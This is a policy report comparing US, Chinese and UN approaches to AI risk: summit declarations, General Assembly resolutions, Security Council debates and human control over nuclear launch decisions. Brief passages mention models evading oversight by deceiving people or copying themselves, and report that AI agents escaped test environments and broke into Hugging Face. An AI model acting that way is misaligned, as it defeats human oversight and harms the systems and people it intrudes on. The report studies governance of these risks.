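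China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, the date of the official announcement cited in SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it. The table compares the two documents, and its Chinese column is based on Sheehan and Singer's account.

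| Risk category | America's AI Action Plan | Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch decisions | Not listed as a risk | No entry; "nuclear" refers to knowledge of how to make weapons |
| Autonomous weapons | Military autonomy appears as something to develop and test | No entry |
| Misuse by non-state actors | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Terrorists obtaining weapons knowledge; criminals training "malicious models" |
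| Loss of control | No scenario named; research on understanding and controlling models | Named directly; humans keep the final decision, with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations |
| Harms to citizens | Fake evidence in court, political bias in models, changes to jobs | Politically sensitive content, falling demand for labour, emotional dependence on AI |

Misuse is the only row in which the two columns closely match. The two military rows are nearly empty, partly because a civilian standards committee wrote one text and the other is mostly an economic programme. Both governments still have views on military risks. Camp and Bachman note that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, but a reader would not learn of that agreement from Siddiqui and colleagues' eight categories or from these two documents.

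The two governments disagree about harms to citizens more than the table row suggests. Under the American plan, NIST is to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework, and officials are to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The Chinese framework treats politically sensitive content as a central danger. Both governments worry about political content in AI, but each would consider some of the other's safeguards part of the problem.

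The treatment of loss of control changed most on the Chinese side. It was a scattered concern in the documents of 2024, and it now heads an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. However, the framework also uses "loss of control" for the spread of weapons knowledge to extremists, which this report calls misuse. Sheehan and Singer see in the document a fear that AI could escape human control, and with it the party's control. According to China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the regulator's website that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. An American negotiator might accept the aim of protecting humanity's survival but not that of protecting social stability.

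More technical-sounding words present the same difficulty. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Siddiqui and colleagues found that when CAICT began testing models on hazardous chemicals, it classified them under content security, alongside gambling and pornography. Under Biden's order, the question was how much AI would add to what a would-be weapon maker could already find on the internet. A model that refused to name a poison but helped with the laboratory work could pass the Chinese test and fail the American one.

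Publication does not commit a government to much either. Framework 2.0 is not binding, though Sheehan and Singer expect parts of it to become standards quickly, because TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first version and called for help with a risk-grading standard ten days after the second. But they point out that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control political content. Drafters can also remove a risk. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in its 2024 safety requirements for generative AI, then dropped the mention from a later draft. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on the same subject, took effect that November.

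American policy has moved back towards testing, but on a voluntary basis. In June 2026 Trump signed an order telling agencies to design a scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. GCSP describes the order as focused on cybersecurity and opposed to compulsory licensing. GCSP also sees a rough consensus that models should get special scrutiny once their training uses around 10²⁶ calculations. It finds that figure in South Korean rules and a similar one in a Chinese threshold, and Biden's revoked order used it too. According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 instead grades systems by their level of intelligence, their use and the scale of that use, which leaves much more room for argument about how to grade a particular model.

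China now also has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Wasil and Durgin noted in 2024 that it had announced none, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) has since described the creation of CnAISDA, a Chinese AI safety organisation that Carnegie thinks could give foreign researchers a way to engage on shared catastrophic risks. The two governments may still prefer to hold talks in different forums. The Chinese statements that Wasil and Durgin collected favour an international institution within the United Nations framework, while an American bill they quote would build coalitions of "like-minded countries".

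### What the experts agree on

The *International AI Safety Report* gives a wider view of scientific opinion. Governments commissioned it at Britain's AI summit in 2023, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts. It covers eight risks, from criminal use and cyberattacks to lost jobs.

Experts are most confident about risks that have already caused harm. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked attackers are using general-purpose AI in cyber operations. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon, but it remains hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still hinders people.

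Some experts think severe loss-of-control scenarios are implausible, while others think even human extinction is possible. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will use them. The report's judgement that current systems could not cause such a scenario is based on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the models released in 2026.

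The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition included. None of its eight risk sections is about nuclear launch decisions or autonomous weapons. It therefore cannot show whether experts worry more about rogue AI than about bias or autonomous weapons.

The report's advisory panel includes nominees from 29 countries, among them China, France, India and the United Kingdom, and from the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The United States has no nominee. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The panel gave only technical feedback and the report does not necessarily represent any government's views, so China's presence on the panel is weak evidence of Chinese policy. The American refusal is also weak evidence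 that Washington denies the risks, because it ordered a testing scheme for frontier models four months later.

The same few scientists also appear across these sources. Bengio chairs the report, and Wasil and Durgin include his Senate testimony among their American examples, though he works in Montreal. Their Chinese examples include Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, who is a senior adviser to the report. Both men helped found a series of scientists' dialogues that in April 2026 produced a joint statement on AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The sources are therefore less independent than they look, and a warning that appears in all three may come from the same person.

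Russia hardly appears in this evidence. Siddiqui and colleagues compared only the United States and China, as did Wasil and Durgin. The British government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* shows that the panel began with the 30 countries invited to the 2023 summit, which did not include Russia. Russia has a national AI strategy, which Putin approved in 2019 and revised in 2024. Its principles include security and technological sovereignty, but they are too general to show whether the government worries more about terrorists using a powerful model or about depending on foreign software. Russia's votes and objections in international negotiations are better evidence of its concerns.

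## What have governments agreed at summits and at the United Nations?

Governments have issued four declarations at AI summits since 2023. Russia has endorsed only the latest, from New Delhi, which does not contain the word "risk". The first, from Bletchley Park, contains it more than fifteen times. The United States and China both signed that declaration, but Britain had not invited Russia to the summit. The United Nations also produced several texts in the same period, and the Security Council discussed AI.

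### Four summits

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, 28 countries and the European Union agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the most capable models could do serious, "even catastrophic" harm, through intentional misuse or "unintended issues of control". They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but also mentioned bias, privacy and disinformation. They did not specify who might misuse a model, so the wording fits a foreign intelligence service as well as a terrorist.

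The signatories promised to study the risks together and to keep meeting. Each would write its own policies, and they accepted that these might differ "based on national circumstances". They encouraged companies to test their models and to be open about their plans, but required nothing of them. On the four-level scale, the declaration is a joint statement with a commitment to keep talking. It still matters because no later summit declaration has both American and Chinese signatures under a passage on losing control of AI.

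South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces the summit's three texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on a short declaration and an annex on safety research, and the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer statement. India joined the ministers' statement, but neither China nor Russia is listed on any of the three texts.

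The ministers were far more specific than the Bletchley signatories. They recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. One threshold might be reached when a model could guide a novice through laboratory work that now takes a trained chemist.

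This plan to propose a limit was the closest any of the four summits came to setting one. It was also narrow, since the ministers spoke of managing risks from "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which leaves out a model that an army builds for its own use.

The leaders' declaration promotes democratic values and a code of conduct drawn up by the G7 group of rich democracies, which would explain China's absence from it. The ministers' statement has neither, but it relies heavily on government AI safety institutes, which China did not have at the time, and on outside evaluation of frontier models. Either may have deterred China, but this is a guess.

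The annex's one practical result was the international network for safety research that its signatories wanted. A group of government institutes held the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, without China. The network is a working mechanism in that its members compare testing methods, but it places no limits on anyone.

The third summit met in Paris in February 2025. The copy of the summit's declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, and AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gives a slightly higher count. China, India and France signed the declaration, but the United States, Britain and Russia did not.

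The Paris signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but their statement does not mention biological weapons or AI escaping human oversight, the dangers those summits had singled out. It also omits the thresholds, although Paris was the deadline for them. The only risk it mentions is to "information integrity", roughly whether people can trust what they read and hear. Most of the text is about wider access to AI, open models, energy use, jobs and preventing a few companies from dominating the market.

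Neither the US nor Britain immediately explained its refusal to sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). AL24 News attributed the refusals broadly to national interests and regulation. The British government later said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. If these were the real reasons, Britain found too little in the text about security and the US objected to the prospect of more regulation, so a redraft that satisfied one might well have made the other less willing to sign.

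India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, and this time the United States, Britain and Russia all endorsed the declaration. Fortune (2026) reported that it came out a day later than most people expected, with the support of 88 countries and organisations. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 89. The total reached 91 by 24 February after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

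The New Delhi text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety". Its endorsers mostly "take note" of optional resources, such as a charter on access to AI, a collection of testing tools and a guide to retraining workers. On danger, they agree that it is important to understand "potential security aspects" better, and they recognise the value of voluntary measures led by industry. The United States, China and Russia could all endorse the text because it did not require them to do anything or to agree on what might go wrong.

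### Two resolutions in one year

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it and more than 120 countries sponsored it. It passed by consensus, so neither China nor Russia opposed its adoption. Two months later, leaders at the Seoul summit noted the consensus with approval.

The American resolution is about using "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for economic and social development, and it covers only non-military uses. The risks it lists are mostly to citizens, including discrimination, invasion of privacy and damage to reliable information. It briefly mentions accidents and malicious actors. Its firmest passage calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot be operated in line with human-rights law. Like other Assembly resolutions, it is only a recommendation.

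China's resolution followed on 1 July 2024, also by consensus and also limited to non-military uses. According to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026), 140 countries supported it, and it urges the international community to widen developing countries' access to AI. It also favours a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase Chinese diplomats could cite against American export controls on chips. The United States supported the resolution anyway, presumably because the phrase did not oblige it to license any chip exports.

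The table shows how the adopted texts treat each category of risk. "Dropped" means the risk was named in an earlier summit's text but not in this one. "Excluded" means the drafters left military uses out of the text's scope.

| Text | Backed by | Nuclear launch decisions | Autonomous weapons | Misuse by non-state actors | Loss of control | Harms to citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Absent | Absent | Misuse named, but not by whom | Named | Named: bias, privacy, deceptive content |
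| US-led resolution, March 2024 | UN members, by consensus | Excluded | Excluded | Softened to "malicious actors" | Softened to accidents | Named: discrimination, privacy, false information |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Absent | Absent | Named: chemical and biological weapons | Named: evading oversight, self-copying | Softened to general principles |
| China-led resolution, July 2024 | UN members, by consensus | Excluded | Excluded | General wording on safety | General wording on safety | Softened; mainly unequal access |
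| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Absent | Absent, apart from a mention of humanitarian law | Dropped | Dropped | Named: information integrity |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Absent | Absent | Dropped; only "security aspects" | Dropped | Softened; mainly workers' skills |

The military columns are empty because the organisers and drafters excluded the subject, and governments argue about weapons in other forums. The empty columns therefore don't show whether the major powers care about military uses of AI.

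Statements with more signatories seem to be vaguer. The Seoul ministers used the word "risk" more than twenty times, and the Bletchley signatories used it somewhat less often. The much larger group in Paris used it once, and the largest group, in New Delhi, didn't use it at all. Counting words is crude, but reading the texts gives the same impression.

The size of the group may not explain why some texts are vaguer than others. The Seoul leaders' declaration had only 11 signatories, the fewest of any text, yet it is vaguer than the statement their ministers agreed a day later. Both of the vague summit texts with many signatories also came after the Trump administration, which dislikes AI regulation, took office in January 2025, and their hosts, France and India, were keen to talk about investment and access. Six or seven texts are too few to separate the effect of membership from that of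 timing. Only three of the texts, the two resolutions and the New Delhi declaration, have been accepted by the United States, China and Russia alike. None of these three texts describes a frontier danger as precisely as the Seoul ministers did.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations now also has two permanent bodies for civilian AI. Governments agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. Russia distanced itself from the pact. The Paris signatories repeated the commitment in February 2025, and in August 2025 the Assembly settled the details in a resolution it adopted without a vote.

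The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise the research on what AI can do and what harm it might cause, without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and others discuss how to govern AI. The Assembly limited both to the non-military domain. That limit is hard to apply because the same language model can sort a hospital's records, which the Panel may study, and help an air force choose targets, which is outside the Panel's mandate.

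The United States turned against the Panel in February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint its members. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. The Panel cannot dictate anything, so the United States was probably objecting to what it might lead to.

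By September 2026 the Panel's experts had issued a brief on AI agents. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments that July and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel can evidently discuss loss of control, at least when it happens in a civilian company.

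The Dialogue is weaker by design. The Assembly set the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and asked the co-chairs for a summary of the discussion. Delegates therefore had no joint declaration to accept or refuse, and the meeting produced at most a record of their views. The co-chairs of the second meeting, due in New York in 2027, are supposed to look for "common understandings" among governments to feed into a review of the Compact.

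Russia tried to shape that work in advance by bringing a 13-point draft resolution on supporting the Panel and the Dialogue to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, in November 2026. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access and leaves out military uses.

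The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. Russian outlets report 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which drew on a UN press release, reports 47. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

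Russia and the Western states give different reasons for the objections to Russia's draft resolution. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reported that Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said Western states objected above all to sharing technology and helping poorer countries develop, and were using pretexts to delay decisions. The objections that EconoTimes lists are mostly about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The US delegate objected more to the content, saying the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

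Some supporters had reservations as well. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate properly in the second Dialogue.

### Access and limits

Governments don't always agree to spread AI more readily than to limit it, although the New Delhi declaration and the two resolutions of 2024 might suggest that they do. Russia's draft on access won 79 votes, while the resolution on autonomous weapons of December 2025 won 164 and the one on AI in nuclear command and control won 118. Most countries have no advanced AI weapons and no nuclear forces, so they lose nothing by voting to limit them.

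The pattern holds much better for the major powers. The United States and Russia voted against both of those resolutions on military AI but accepted all three broad texts on development. A leading power can easily make a voluntary promise of access because it can decide later what to share, whereas limits on weapons would apply to the leading powers themselves.

Russia's draft offered access without limits and still divided governments. This may be partly because of its sponsors, since European governments were unlikely to support a text from Russia, Belarus and North Korea in the fifth year of the full-scale war in Ukraine, whatever it contained. But the draft also raised two questions that the New Delhi endorsers had avoided, namely whether a few countries hold too much of the technology and what role the United Nations should have in dealing with that.

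### Who should govern

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected international bodies' efforts to assert central control over AI. He argued that broad regulation would stifle innovation and concentrate power, and that sovereign nations should decide for themselves. A year later he urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions and to share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

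Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there, CNews reported. Washington would therefore be wary of a global regulator even if it trusted it, because regulation could slow the United States more than its rivals (the relative gains problem).

Chinese officials say that AI could become limited to a few rich countries and companies, and that separate national rules leave gaps. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help developing countries. According to CNews, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, has called the opposing position an attempt by "some major powers" to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony. He did not name the United States, but the reference was clear.

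China's stated reasons also match its interests. It has many partners among developing countries, each with one vote in the General Assembly, and wider access to technology would weaken American export controls. Chinese diplomats describe the UN as the main channel for governing AI, but China has also proposed a new organisation in Shanghai, where, as founder and host, it could expect more influence than it has at the UN.

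Neither government's view of the UN depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. The Trump administration ordered a testing scheme for frontier models in June 2026 and agreed to an incident channel with Beijing in September, so it must see some danger in the models. It prefers to deal with that danger at home or with one rival at a time. It would probably still prefer this even if American and Chinese scientists fully agreed on the Panel's next report.

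### The Security Council

The Security Council has 15 members and, unlike the General Assembly, can make decisions that bind every UN member. Any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) can veto these decisions. At its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China warned against letting the technology become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The Council later held a three-hour debate on AI, recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

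The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. France called the meeting and argued that AI was a matter for the Council because it was making dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Kratsios replied that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Fu called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation.

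Executives from three AI companies also spoke. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested "narrow" agreements that every member state could support, starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI and recommended open-source models as a remedy. Both have commercial reasons for their advice, since testing standards would also apply to Anthropic's competitors and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Still, Amodei's ban fits the evidence in the table better than a general treaty would, because it covers a single harm and would not require any army to give up a lawful weapon.

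There is no public sign that the Council adopted a resolution or formal statement on frontier AI in the following two months. Latvia, which held the presidency in November, set up an informal expert group on emerging threats with Greece and convened another debate on 24 November. At that debate, India's ambassador called the misuse of AI by terrorists a matter of grave concern, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres said that "killer robots" must have no place in the future, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). He also urged countries to establish AI safety safeguards within a year, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported.

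Before that debate, Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, said the Council did not intend to set global rules for AI. In Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*, she called that a task for the General Assembly, which can only recommend such rules.

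## Can nuclear powers agree to keep AI out of launch decisions?

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly recommended that humans stay in control of nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-weapon state, including the Security Council's five permanent members, abstained or voted against the resolution, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. Yet all of the five permanent members except Russia had already endorsed some version of the principle, in statements that the resolution quotes. They differ over how much of nuclear command and control the principle should cover and who may ask them to follow it.

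### Before the order to launch

Software can shape a nuclear decision well before a leader makes it. Satellites and radars watch for launches, and software may distinguish missile exhaust from sunlight or burning gas. Analysts compare the warning with other intelligence, such as the position of a rival's submarines, and software may pick out patterns for them. Staff officers prepare options for the leader, and software may rank these or estimate casualties. Communications links carry any order to launch crews, and software may route it around damaged equipment or check that the order is genuine. AI would have launch authority, the power to give the order, only if a program could order a launch without a person's approval.

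A promise that humans will make the final decision rules out only that last case. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), members of the UN General Assembly also expressed concern about the earlier stages, where AI could distort the information leaders rely on and leave them less time to act. They also mentioned biased training data, intruders and "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) likewise warns that AI may shorten the time to respond and make failures harder to correct.

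In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust and warned of five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and partly because he did not fully trust the new system. An officer who had worked for years with a program that was almost always right might have passed the warning on.

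Some invented numbers show how errors at different stages can combine. Suppose a warning program never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. In calm times, suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. If the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is:

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1 per cent

In a severe crisis the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in a thousand, and the same alarm would mean something very different:

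0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001) ≈ 91 per cent

Suppose another program, which summarises intelligence, misreports a military exercise as preparations for war. The president's advisers therefore mistake a calm period for a severe crisis. They report that an attack is about 90 per cent likely, when the right figure is about 1 per cent. The president still makes the final decision, as promised, but the reasons for it came from two programs.

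AI could also make these stages safer. A better program might have correctly identified the sunlight in 1983, and faster analysis could give a leader more minutes to think. So the nuclear powers talk about keeping humans in control rather than keeping AI out of the whole system.

### A sentence that took more than a year

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that this was the two countries' first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI, and that it took more than a year to negotiate.

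The delay seems odd, because Sullivan himself says it would be hard to find a reasonable person who wanted to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He attributes it to Chinese officials' inherent scepticism of American proposals to reduce risk, and to Russia's earlier opposition to similar language in multilateral bodies. If China accepted the wording in talks with Washington, it would visibly separate itself from Moscow. China would therefore give up almost no military advantage by keeping the promise, but making it had a diplomatic drawback. The model of cooperation earlier in this report omits that drawback because it covers only what states gain or lose after they have agreed.

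American and Chinese diplomats and experts had also met in Geneva earlier in 2024 for a long session on AI risks. Sullivan says the session produced no significant results, though both sides identified areas that needed more work. He has an obvious interest in presenting the later statement as a hard-won success. Still, his account of Russia's attitude fits its vote at the United Nations a year later.

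Biden and Xi's statement covers the launch decision but not the steps before it. The United States, Britain and France have made a broader commitment, which they call long-standing, to maintain human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" includes warning and analysis, and "executing" includes the communications that carry an order. But each government decides for itself what is "critical". It could decide that a program that cleans up radar images is not critical, even though an officer sees only the cleaned-up image.

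The three governments repeated this wording in October 2025, when Trump was president. The United States has therefore kept the principle of human control over nuclear weapons through a change of administration, even though it dropped much of the previous administration's AI policy.

### Why the nuclear powers did not vote for the resolution

Mexico brought the resolution to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which approved it at the end of October 2025. The General Assembly then adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other governments how they carry out those policies. It also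 calls for further talks on common understandings and confidence-building measures.

The table compares how far the three formulas reach.

| Stage | Biden and Xi, 2024 | United States, Britain and France | General Assembly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Not covered | Covered if critical | Probably covered, but not named |
| Analysis | Not covered | Covered if critical | Covered where it is part of the command system |
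| Decision support | Not covered | Covered if critical | Covered |
| Communications | Not covered | Covered if critical | Named |
| Launch decision | Covered | Covered | Covered |

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also delivered for Britain and the United States, gives one reason for rejecting the text: it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The statement then repeats the three governments' commitment to human control.

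The complaint is partly fair. The only benefits the resolution mentions are for disarmament, such as better verification, and it doesn't mention more reliable warning. But other governments made much the same complaint and voted differently. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland said the text could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but voted in favour. Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and abstained. So the three governments that voted against probably had other reasons too.

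One likely reason is the link to disarmament. The resolution opens by reaffirming that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, and the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears four times. France, Britain and the United States rely on nuclear deterrence. In the same statement, they said they had not supported several other resolutions partly because these did not reflect steps that some nuclear states had already taken. A government can agree with everything the resolution says about human control and still not want to endorse its case for disarmament.

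The United States also has doubts about the UN as a forum. It voted against a broader companion resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. According to the Arms Control Association, the American delegation said the newer text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The nuclear resolution calls for further talks in UN bodies, which would raise the same worry.

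Secrecy may also matter, even though the resolution makes any reporting voluntary. A defence ministry could require an officer to confirm every launch warning but refuse to tell 192 other governments which software the officer uses.

Mexico had already tried to make its text easier to accept. Egypt, which voted in favour, told the committee that the draft had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported it. Switzerland praised the same changes for broadening support. If none of the five permanent members voted for even a weaker draft, further rewording within the same forum may not achieve much.

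China did not vote for the resolution either, although its members had quoted Xi's statement with Biden and urged other states to make similar ones. Russia voted against it, for reasons that are less clear. Sullivan reports that Russia had opposed such wording before but does not explain why.

The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2026, though it is unclear whether members have voted on a successor text. India told the First Committee on 19 October that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India's position is close to what Biden and Xi said, and it also leaves open the use of AI in the stages before that decision.

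In early December, 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called for full human control and warned about AI in nuclear command, ETV Bharat reported. All nine nuclear-armed states, the only ones that can act on such calls, stayed away from the meeting. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, an analysis from the Indian think tank ORF, attributes the limits of the 2025 resolution to a similar divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

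The older Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has the advantage of including the five permanent members, but its review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) noted.

### Shenzhen

When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they could have settled this question with one sentence in their joint declaration. Russia only had to accept what the United States and China had already affirmed. The full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear risk, and does not mention AI or human control.

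The leaders repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and said their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they set no date. Trump's stated goal was denuclearisation, but the meeting produced neither reductions nor a timetable for negotiating them, according to Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*. The Korea Times reported that Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

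The 2024 statement is still bilateral, because the three leaders publicly agreed that nuclear war must not happen without adding a commitment to keep AI from starting one. The omission does not show that any of the three rejected human control. The declaration is short and also leaves out every specific measure to prevent an accidental launch, and Trump and Xi discussed AI separately that day. Perhaps nobody proposed a sentence on human control, or perhaps Russia refused it.

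The sentence about nuclear war was not new either. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on it in 1985, and all five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it in January 2022. The next month Russia invaded Ukraine and Putin raised the alert level of his nuclear forces. Such a statement can be sincere and still have little effect on how a government uses nuclear threats.

The promised dialogue may matter more than the declaration. *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Trump as saying the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to lessen the risk of nuclear weapons being used, and Xi as calling for "every effort" to prevent nuclear war. In such talks, the countries could discuss human control of launch decisions without discussing how many warheads each has.

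### Is this the easiest risk to agree on?

There is a good case that nuclear powers can agree to keep AI out of launch decisions. A launch based on a software error would be a disaster for the country that launched as well as for its target. Presidents who would not let a colonel start a nuclear war also have little reason to let a program do it. States can ban machines from having launch authority without giving up a warhead or a missile, and the ban would not threaten any leader's hold on power.

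Outsiders cannot verify whether a state complies, which is the weak point of such an agreement. Algorithms are much harder to count than missiles, as Sullivan points out, and no nuclear power is likely to let inspectors into its command system.

This may not matter much for the narrow promise, because if neither side wants to give a program launch authority, neither has much reason to cheat. The broader promise is harder, because a state might gain military value from a program that detects and interprets an attack faster than any analyst. The state might gradually reduce the human check until an officer has only a few seconds to press "confirm", and a rival could not see the change. Even the state's own government might not notice if one of its intelligence agencies began using AI to write the summaries its nuclear staff relied on.

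Sceptics would overstate their case slightly if they said that the nuclear powers have agreed only to forbid what none of them intended to do. In the early 1980s, Soviet designers considered a system that would retaliate automatically if an American strike killed the leadership. By most accounts, they rejected the fully automatic version and built one, known as Perimeter, that left the last step to officers in a bunker. A state that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war has a reason to automate, and faster missiles would strengthen that reason. Perimeter might also help explain Russia's dislike of the wording, though this is speculation.

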